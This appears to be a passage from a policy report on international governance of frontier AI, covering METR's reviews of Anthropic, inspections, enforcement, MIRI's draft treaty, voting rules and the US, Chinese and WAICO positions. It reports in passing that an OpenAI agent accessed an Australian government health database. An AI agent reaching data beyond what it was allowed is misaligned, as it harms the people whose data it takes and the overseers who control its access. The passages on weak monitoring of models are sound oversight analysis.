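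METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and details after the company commented. Even with this limited access, METR saw examples missing from the public version that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

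The review shows that capable outsiders can find weak points in a developer's argument and disagree with it in public, but not that they can certify a model as safe. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities also has to be rechecked whenever those abilities improve.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which dealt with automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An inspector who can question a company's classification of its own models is useful, even without a firm answer. In the accompanying assessment, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers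 on both sides were unsure how to put it together, so the work still required judgement despite the better access.

Anthropic announced a new arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff would have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis but can still redact confidential information.

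A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such a plan could not work because METR had too few staff, Anthropic could withdraw its access, and people at the two organisations were too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right that METR is not comparable to a bank supervisor, whose powers come from law. But METR has published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, so it is too strong to say that the arrangement provides no check.

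An international body backed by a treaty could solve the problem of revocable access, but it would still have to interpret the same ambiguous evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which is some evidence that competing companies could accept a common inspector. However, all four companies are American and took part voluntarily.

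### Staff interviews and whistleblowers

Employees may know things that logs don't record, such as why a team started a training run or whether a manager ignored a warning. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Five included whistleblower protection, and four included interviews or other human intelligence.

Inspectors would still need to check what staff tell them. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, question framing and limited answer choices in a staff survey that Anthropic had used to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the company's conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Private interviews would let inspectors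 ask follow-up questions and compare answers, though employees could still be mistaken about what their models can do.

Employees also take a risk when they talk, because many own shares in the company and have signed confidentiality agreements. California's SB 53 protects certain staff of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or designated people inside the company. But an employee who took the same information to an international inspectorate might have no protection and could be sued for revealing trade secrets. Treaty members would therefore have to make such reports lawful in their own countries and forbid companies from punishing employees who make them.

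That would be of little use in a country where employees feared their own government. The UN Security Council faced this problem in Iraq in 2002, and gave weapons inspectors the right to interview people in private and to take them and their families abroad to do so. Few governments would accept such a rule for their AI researchers, whom they may regard as a strategic asset. Inspectors would probably learn much more from staff in open societies than in closed ones, which could make the open societies look worse.

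### Trade secrets and the chemical weapons inspectors

Chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with commercial secrets for decades. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Many of the chemicals it monitors have ordinary uses, so its inspectors regularly visit private factories. The convention lists the main chemicals in three schedules according to their risk and commercial uses, and applies the strictest rules to those with few uses outside weapons.

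The OPCW also has the power to carry out challenge inspections, which would be very useful to an AI inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection of any site on the other's territory, public or private, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

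Under managed access, the host can protect its secrets by covering sensitive equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their traces, so that inspectors do not learn the formula of a commercial product. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

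Much of this would work in a data centre. Inspectors could count chips, read power meters and check seals without seeing any code. A trusted computer could report only whether a run had exceeded the permitted number of operations, much as the chemical analysis shows only whether a listed substance is present.

Managed access is less suited to judging a model's abilities. A chemist can test for nerve agent without learning how a factory makes its pesticide, but METR's most informative evidence about Anthropic was mostly what the company wanted to keep from competitors. An inspector who learned of a better training method would also remember it after leaving. Tests that report only a score would protect the method, but inspectors would have little way to tell whether the developer had run the model properly.

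The host of a challenge inspection may wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting inspectors into the site. Chemical traces often outlast this delay, but digital records may not. An AI treaty would need continuous logs that the operator could not change without leaving evidence, so that inspectors could detect a violation even if they arrived after it ended.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years. A government that requests one must openly accuse another state, may have to reveal intelligence, and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. A US law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how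 much. An AI inspectorate would probably get more use from short-notice visits to sites it chose itself, partly at random, because these would not require one government to accuse another.

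## Enforcement when a state or company breaks the rules

Nearly every international body can report a breach of its rules but relies on its member states to act on the report. The IAEA can itself penalize a state by ending its assistance, asking for the return of material it supplied, and suspending the state's rights as a member. These penalties have little effect on a government that gets little from the agency, so serious cases go to the UN Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions.

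### From a finding to the Security Council

When the IAEA's Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it calls on the state to correct the breach. The agency's Statute also requires the Board to report the breach to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but sets no deadline. With Iran, the Board has twice found a breach in one resolution and referred it in another, months later. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to then.

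The gap between a finding of non-compliance and sanctions leaves time for negotiation, but the offender can use it too. According to NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group, the IAEA Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions in December, 15 months after the finding. The second case has moved more slowly. The Board made its finding on 12 June 2025 (Express Tribune, 2026) and did not refer Iran to the Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later.

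That referral went to a divided Council. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The General Assembly met two weeks later to examine the veto, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reported, but it cannot overturn one.

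Diplomats had already found a partial way around the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, a party could complain that Iran had broken its promises, and the old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote to bring the sanctions back, but could not use its veto to block their return. The sanctions returned in 2025, though Russia maintains that the resolution behind the deal has since expired. Extending the mandate of the experts who monitor sanctions still took an ordinary vote, which a permanent member could veto. An AI treaty that copied this mechanism would have to protect both the penalties and the people who monitor them from a veto.

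### When the offender has a veto

The Council would be even less useful against the leading AI states. The United States and China, which together have about 90% of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers, both hold a veto. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so each could block such measures against itself. Each could also protect a friendly government, as Russia and China protected Iran, so the Council would be useful mainly against a country that no permanent member wanted to defend.

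A veto is also easier to justify when the facts are in doubt. Russia, China and Iran jointly stated that the September referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), although nobody disputed that inspectors had been unable to see the bombed sites. A government defending an AI company would often have more room to dispute the facts, since capable experts can interpret the same test results differently.

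Negotiators could leave the Council out and let the AI body's own members decide by majority, but the leading states might refuse to join a body that could outvote them. Negotiators could also avoid a collective decision by writing the penalties into each member's law beforehand, as in the stricter version of jurisdictional certification.

### Penalties short of force

Most of the available penalties belong to governments or companies, not to the international body.

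| Measure | Who holds it | How fast it works | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the breach | The international body | Days after a finding | The offender may stop cooperating |
| Cutting off shared models or other benefits | The companies and states that provide them | Hours for online access | Lost customers, who may turn to a rival |
| Withdrawing a licence | The national regulator | Days in an emergency, much longer if the company goes to court | Lost jobs and tax, and a weaker domestic industry |
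| Stopping chip sales | The states where chip companies and their suppliers are based | At once for new chips, years for installed ones | Lost sales, and a stronger reason for others to make their own |
| Trade restrictions and sanctions | Governments, or the Security Council | Months or years | Lost trade and possible retaliation |

Publicity worked on Thailand because other countries' regulators and airlines reacted to the red flag. An AI company might lose very little from bad publicity if its customers care mainly about how good its model is. Publicity can also lead a state to cut off inspectors' access, as Iran did when it cancelled its inspection agreement over the Board's resolution of November 2025.

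Cutting off access is faster, since a provider can block a country's accounts within hours. The US Commerce Department's order in June 2026 showed that a government can make a provider do this. Losing access would worry a state that ran its hospitals or tax office on a foreign model, but not one with good models of its own or a downloaded copy of an open model.

A national regulator has the most direct power over a company. Rost gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025 and can order recalls or withdraw permission to sell. If an AI regulator had similar powers, courts and police could enforce its orders. But the regulator answers to the state where the company is based. If that state's government approved the violation, or ran the project itself, nobody would withdraw the licence.

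### Chip supply

Cutting off the supply of AI chips is the best way to put pressure on a state, because it cannot easily replace them. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together stop most sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A ban would stop a country from adding computing power, but the country could still use its existing chips for several years, so the ban would do little about a training run already under way.

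Gomes describes how buyers get round such bans, at first by smuggling chips, using types that the rules do not cover, or renting computing power abroad, and later by using larger numbers of weaker chips. DeepSeek built R1 under severe American export restrictions, which suggests that a ban can slow a capable developer without stopping it. A long ban also gives the target a strong reason to build its own chip factories, as China is doing, and once those factories can compete, withholding chips no longer puts pressure on it. Nobody could easily use chip supply against the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.

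Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish between measures that prevent a violation and those that punish one afterwards. Export bans and seizures of smuggled chips do not stop chips already in use. A chip that stopped running unless the authorities renewed its licence would prevent the violation, and would make controls on chip supply take effect much faster. Engineers have not yet made such locks secure enough for a treaty.

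Broad sanctions are slower still. The Council first imposed them on Iran in 2006, and Iran agreed to limit its enrichment only in 2015. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and the harm grows with the size of the target's economy. Sanctions on the United States or China would be so expensive that few governments would impose them over a training run.

### The strictest design

Researchers have drafted treaties with much stronger enforcement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a far more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's founder, Eliezer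 Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, had argued in a book that year that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The draft would therefore stop the development of superintelligence until it could be made safe, possibly for decades.

The rules depend on the size of the training run:

- **Up to 10²² operations:** developers need no permission.
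- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** the developer hands over its code and data for review and uses only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval.
- **Above 10²⁴:** no one may train the model.

People could keep using existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ operations. The upper limit was low even in 2025, when 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose it to leave a margin for better algorithms, and would also prohibit research into more efficient training. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

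The low limit makes smuggling a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the $160 million smuggling network that Gomes describes could have supplied roughly 5,000 chips. At the rate used in the earlier inspection example, those chips would take about 19 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, but less than a week to complete one of 10²⁴. Customs officers would have to catch much smaller shipments to enforce the MIRI limit than most of the thresholds now in law.

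An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. Coalition members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to states outside the coalition. Those states would lose the right to own large numbers of chips but could still rent computing power for AI in members' monitored data centres.

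If sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council failed, a member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, even if the target had not joined the treaty. In an emergency, a member could skip the earlier steps. It would need credible evidence and would have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The draft prohibits occupation and regime change. The other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression.

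Although the draft is severe, it does not solve the problem of the veto. Both Council members must approve a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. No single member can block such an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Either power could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The other would then have to accept the violation or act alone, and the draft lets it use force. If the Council later reviewed the attack, the attacker could veto any criticism.

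### Objections to the draft

Military enforcement could start a war. Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves regardless of a treaty's terms, and that an explicit text would deter cheating and limit when and how they may use force. They want military action to be a last resort. Their argument is reasonable for a small state with one illegal data centre, which would probably give way before anyone attacked it. It is much less convincing for the United States and China, because a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous.

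The draft also reduces the evidence a government needs to justify an attack. Under the draft, anyone who trains a model above the limit without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Training DeepSeek's V3, an ordinary commercial model by the standards of 2025, took more than three times the permitted amount of compute. A government would still have to show that its attack was necessary and proportionate, but not that the model was dangerous.

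It is also uncertain whether force would work. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but they say that precedents in general show a measure is feasible, not that it is effective. The bombing left the IAEA unable to say where Iran's enriched uranium was. Model weights are easier to move than uranium, so a developer that expected an attack could send copies abroad.

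Another objection is that the plan would help authoritarian governments, since it gathers chips in monitored buildings and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This reply is more persuasive the sooner one expects superintelligence. Someone who thinks it is many decades away would be accepting surveillance now for protection from a distant danger.

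The argument against stopping development later, as some would prefer, is that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors, which would take much more intrusive monitoring. This argument has become more pressing since the draft appeared. If Anthropic's July models were already close to automating research, as METR thought possible, a treaty that restricted only new training would still allow people to use them to find better algorithms.

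Some critics object that the plan is too weak because it lets members keep their chips, so a state that decided to cheat openly could start a large training run at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a run by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would rather keep the benefits of existing AI, and are optimistic that good monitoring and political will can stop a cheating state in time.

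### An undeclared training run

Suppose a company in a member state secretly starts a training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips. At the rate used earlier, the run will take 29 days. On day 10, an employee reports it to the international body.

A weak body, with powers like the IAEA's, asks the government for an explanation. The government replies that the chips are serving customers and refuses a visit. The body's board must then meet, hear the evidence and vote. In 1993, the IAEA took more than a month to go from requesting inspections in North Korea to finding it non-compliant, which was quick by the agency's standards. At that pace the board votes after day 40, when the model is finished and the company may have released it. The case then goes to the Security Council, where an ally of the government can veto sanctions. Other countries can still use the finding to warn their companies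 against using the model, and the government may be embarrassed enough to fine the developer.

A strong body follows the timetable in the MIRI draft. The government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, by day 15. Its explanation is unconvincing, and the Executive Council approves an inspection on day 16. The government has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time officials from another member may search anyone who leaves. The inspectors enter on day 17, find the training run and report it. The Council can then demand that the country give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend an attack. If the chips had a remote off switch, which the draft allows for, the run could end that day.

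By then the run would be almost 60% complete. The company would probably have saved copies of the partly trained model, and inspectors would have to find them all. But they would have a chance to stop the company from finishing the model, a chance the weak body never had. If the company were American or Chinese, its government could end the case on day 16 by refusing to approve the inspection.

The difference in speed matters because AI changes so much during a diplomatic dispute. Leading developers release new models every few weeks, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran 15 months after the Board's finding. If sanctions on an AI offender took as long, others could by then repeat the violation with about a quarter of the chips, or about a tenth at the sixfold yearly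 rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated.

Faster procedures leave less time to discover that an accusation is wrong. A sensible compromise would be to make the first step quick and easy to reverse. National regulators could be required to suspend a suspicious run as soon as the international body asked, with a hearing within days and compensation if the developer had done nothing wrong. A mistaken week-long pause would waste money, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model's weights. Sanctions and force do lasting damage, so they should require much stronger evidence. The MIRI draft takes a similar approach to changing its rules. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, for 30 days, until the Council decides whether to keep the change.

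### Leaving the treaty

A state can also escape enforcement by leaving the treaty. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and later tested a nuclear weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal. If an AI treaty had the same notice period, a state would have time for three consecutive training runs of 10²⁶ operations each on 100,000 chips.

The MIRI draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the state would have to send its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment to places the Council controlled, or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still attack it after it left if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence. These terms are far harsher than those of existing treaties, and they depend on the departing state's cooperation. The draft allows withdrawal when a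 state believes its "supreme interests" are at stake, and such a state would be unlikely to give up its chips first.

Scher and colleagues mention several stronger options that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side permanently shut down the other's. Chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Or members could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

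All three would work without the departing state's consent, which makes them better safeguards than a notice period, but states would find them harder to accept. A shutdown switch would let a rival turn off computers that banks and hospitals might depend on, and hackers would have a strong incentive to find a way to use it. The United States and China would be reluctant to build their most valuable data centres on foreign soil. Smaller members would give up less, since many already rely on computing power in other countries.

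## Membership, voting and the positions of the United States and China

MIRI's draft treaty would begin with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. Other governments would have to accept rules they had little part in writing. Most of them have no frontier developer at home, but what those developers build will still affect them. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a report by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The centre found governments working on AI through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN. An international regulator could develop from any of these, and its starting point would largely determine who wrote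 its rules.

### Three ways to begin

| Design | Who writes the rules | How votes count | States without frontier companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal UN body | All members, by negotiation | Usually one vote each, often after a search for consensus | Hold nearly all the votes, but have no authority over the developers |
| Coalition led by one power | Mostly the leading state and its experts | As the first members agree | Get technology, training or market access if they follow the rules |
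| US–China agreement that others join | The two governments | Each of the two can block a decision | Join on terms already set, perhaps with something in return |

A universal body would have the most legitimacy, but states could join it without accepting binding obligations. General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind states, so binding rules would need a treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. If the United States stayed out of the treaty, the other 192 UN members could agree on a limit for frontier training that did not apply to the leading American companies.

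A coalition can move faster because its members already agree on more. Altman's US-led forum would be one such coalition, and China has founded another. The leading state supplies most of the expertise and usually writes the first draft, so the other members mainly decide whether to accept that draft.

The third design has a nuclear precedent. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva, with no article on disarmament. States without nuclear weapons pressed for one, and the final treaty obliges its parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Latecomers can therefore win concessions from two powers that want their signatures. The obligation was vague, however, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons.

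### Counting votes

The same proposal could pass under one voting rule and fail under another. A body with all 193 UN members could give each state one vote and require a two-thirds majority. It could keep the two-thirds rule but weight votes by computing power, which would give the United States about 75% of the votes, China about 15% and all other states together about 10%. Or it could divide members into two groups, with the United States and China in one and the other 191 states in the other, and require a majority in each.

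| Proposal | One state, one vote | Votes weighted by computing power | Majority in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on training that every state except the United States supports | Passes, 192 to 1 | Fails, with 25% | Fails |
| A ban on open frontier models that only the United States and China support | Fails, 2 to 191 | Passes, with 90% | Fails |
| A duty to report incidents that the United States, China and 100 other states support | Fails, with 102 votes when it needs 129 | Passes, with at least 90% | Passes |

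The United States would probably leave the regulator rather than obey a decision on which smaller states had outvoted it. Weighting votes by computing capacity would avoid this problem but give smaller states no protection. It would also reward governments for building more data centres, even though the regulator might want to slow AI development.

Both alternatives to equal votes exist elsewhere. At the International Monetary Fund, votes follow members' financial shares. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85%. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, members can tighten the agreed cuts by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. In practice they have decided by consensus, though each group has negotiated knowing that the other could not outvote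 it.

A voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's seems best for updating thresholds and tests, but it would be difficult to decide who belongs in the frontier group. If the United States and China were the only members, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Adding France or Britain would remove that veto, so neither country would have much reason to agree to it.

### The American position

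President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in his General Assembly speech of 22 September and said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

France had called a Security Council meeting for the following day, the first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In the American statement, as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that he also said the speed of frontier development was no reason to pause. He had already told the Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI, according to *Kratsios On AI*,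 an admiring commentary from the Lexington Institute.

The American government is understandably concerned that its companies would bear most of the cost of any limit on frontier training, while states that bore little of it would hold nearly all the votes in a universal body. A rival could also support strict rules in the hope that American companies would follow them more faithfully than its own. American officials have argued more generally that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, as TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported from the UN dialogue in July.

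But weak rules also expose countries other than the United States to harm. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. That case is better evidence of cross-border harm than the Hugging Face breach, in which both companies were American. Australia could complain to Washington or act against OpenAI under Australian law, but no international agreement entitled it to inspect the company's tests.

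Kratsios objected to governance but not to all cooperation. His wording allows agreements in which the United States keeps control over its own companies, including a deal with China, but rules out a body that could license or inspect American developers without their government's consent.

### The Chinese position

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) summarised his speech. He wanted developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice, and called for a global framework with broad support as soon as possible. He criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to take sides, and said every country had the right to choose its own AI products. On military AI, he said humans must always make the final decision.

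Each of these principles also serves China's interests. The complaint about small circles applies to American alliances and export controls on chips. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so a free choice of products helps them find customers abroad. An appeal to developing countries wins votes in the General Assembly. None of this makes the principles wrong, and the American position serves American companies just as well.

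The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That description is reasonable, but admitting foreign inspectors to a laboratory is much harder than not opposing oversight in general. Xinhua's summary of Fu's speech contains no offer to admit inspectors or accept a limit on training. A specific proposal for inspections that applied equally to China and the United States would be a fair test of China's position, but American opposition to global governance has meant that Beijing has not had to respond to one.

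The other permanent members of the Security Council were also divided. Shang and Tan report that France's foreign minister wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary emphasised safety, transparency from companies and preparation for accidents. Russia's representative said states should decide on controls nationally, and any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Since any participant can block a consensus, Russia's approach would leave a global body about as weak as the American approach would.

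### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Rather than wait for the UN, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote "international cooperation and global governance" on AI. Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day he told a conference in the city that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

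Eight more states signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists these 37 members, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Iran and Vietnam. India and all members of the G7 and the European Union are absent. China is the only member with companies near the AI frontier.

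The agreement establishing WAICO takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first founding member to do so, out of 38 by then, and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

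WAICO deals only with civilian AI, according to an article-by-article review of its agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. It will help members find suppliers and partners, train people, share good practice, develop open-source software, and align their strategies, rules and technical standards. Its functions do not include licensing models, inspecting developers or punishing violations.

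A Council of all the members will make decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. A quorum is two-thirds of the members. The Council must first seek consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With all 38 members voting, a decision would need 26 votes, so any 13 members could block it. If only the minimum of 26 attended and all of them voted, it would need 18. China has no extra votes and no veto.

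WAICO could start work with three members, and two of them would be enough for a meeting. Those two governments could adopt the rules of procedure and choose the first chair before most of the signatories had ratified, and later members would have to accept the results or find the votes to change them. Magliveras overstates the problem in fearing that one state could take decisions alone, because decisions need a two-thirds majority and both governments would have to agree.

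Equal votes also do not give members equal influence. China proposed WAICO, hosts its headquarters and has most of the technology the other members want. A country that trains its officials in Shanghai and builds its public services on Chinese models would find it expensive to adopt incompatible standards later, even if it had voted against the Chinese ones. SESEC, which follows Chinese standardisation for European organisations, says it is unclear whether WAICO will be pluralist or will lead members to adopt Chinese standards.

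Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules, and that the UN would then find its work hard to ignore. That is possible, but binding rules for frontier developers would apply mostly to Chinese companies, which the Chinese government can already regulate without an international organisation. WAICO is more likely to influence how its members use AI than how China develops it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

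Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States in the same week as the Security Council meeting. After the summit, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a September Axios article, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that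 no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

The missing text matters because the promise is vague. A human is "involved" whether an officer studies each target for an hour or approves a list of a hundred in a minute. If the two armed forces understood the promise differently, neither would know when the other had broken it. The incident channel will need similar detail, including what counts as an incident, how soon one government must tell the other, and whether the government receiving a report can ask for evidence. Neither summit produced an announced limit on training or a right of inspection.

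Small agreements can still lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. A channel that officials use regularly might build some trust, and each side would at least learn from false or late reports which promises needed verification. But five years is a long time in AI, and the hotline required much less of either side than an inspection would.

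The channel also does nothing directly for other countries. If an American agent broke into another Australian database, the two governments could discuss it without telling Australia. A simple improvement would be to let other states join the channel, or to require the two governments to warn any country affected by an incident.

### Coalitions without the leading powers

Other governments have tried to make progress without the two powers. On 21 September, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that people must keep control of AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre, who leads the campaign group, welcomed the sentiment but wanted every country to license developers, halt recursive self-improvement and bar from its market any company that did not meet basic safety requirements.

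Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

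A company's signature can extend a coalition's reach into a country that refuses to join. France has no legal power over OpenAI's work in San Francisco, and the American government did not sign, but OpenAI did. But a company can withdraw, and the words "where appropriate" give it plenty of room to avoid a test without withdrawing.

An earlier coalition has had trouble putting its treaty into effect. In 2024 the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations* reported that any state may join if it accepts the terms, and that the convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that no state had done so. The case suggests that governments are more willing to sign AI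 agreements than to be bound by them, even when the agreements do not limit frontier development.

### What smaller states want

The smaller states' first argument is about consent: companies in two countries are building systems that could affect everyone, so everyone should have a say. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting a race without ethical limits while bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. The consent argument is stronger for countries like Barbados, which are too small to set their own rules for companies that want their customers, as Brazil can. A vote may be the only influence they have.

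States may not all need an equal vote on every question. A government can reasonably demand a warning about an attack on its hospitals without demanding a vote on the technical test for automated research. Smaller states might gain more from a firm right to information than from one vote in 193, but they would need some votes to stop the larger states from taking that right away.

Their second argument is about computing power. At the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give countries a basic level of computing power. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments, companies, financial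 institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries.

At the chip rates and prices used earlier, a pool of a thousand Nvidia H100s would cost about $31 million, before buildings, electricity and staff. It could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about three months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost eight years. A pool of this size would be enough to run open models, adapt them to local languages and test them for weaknesses, but it would not make the Caribbean a rival to OpenAI.

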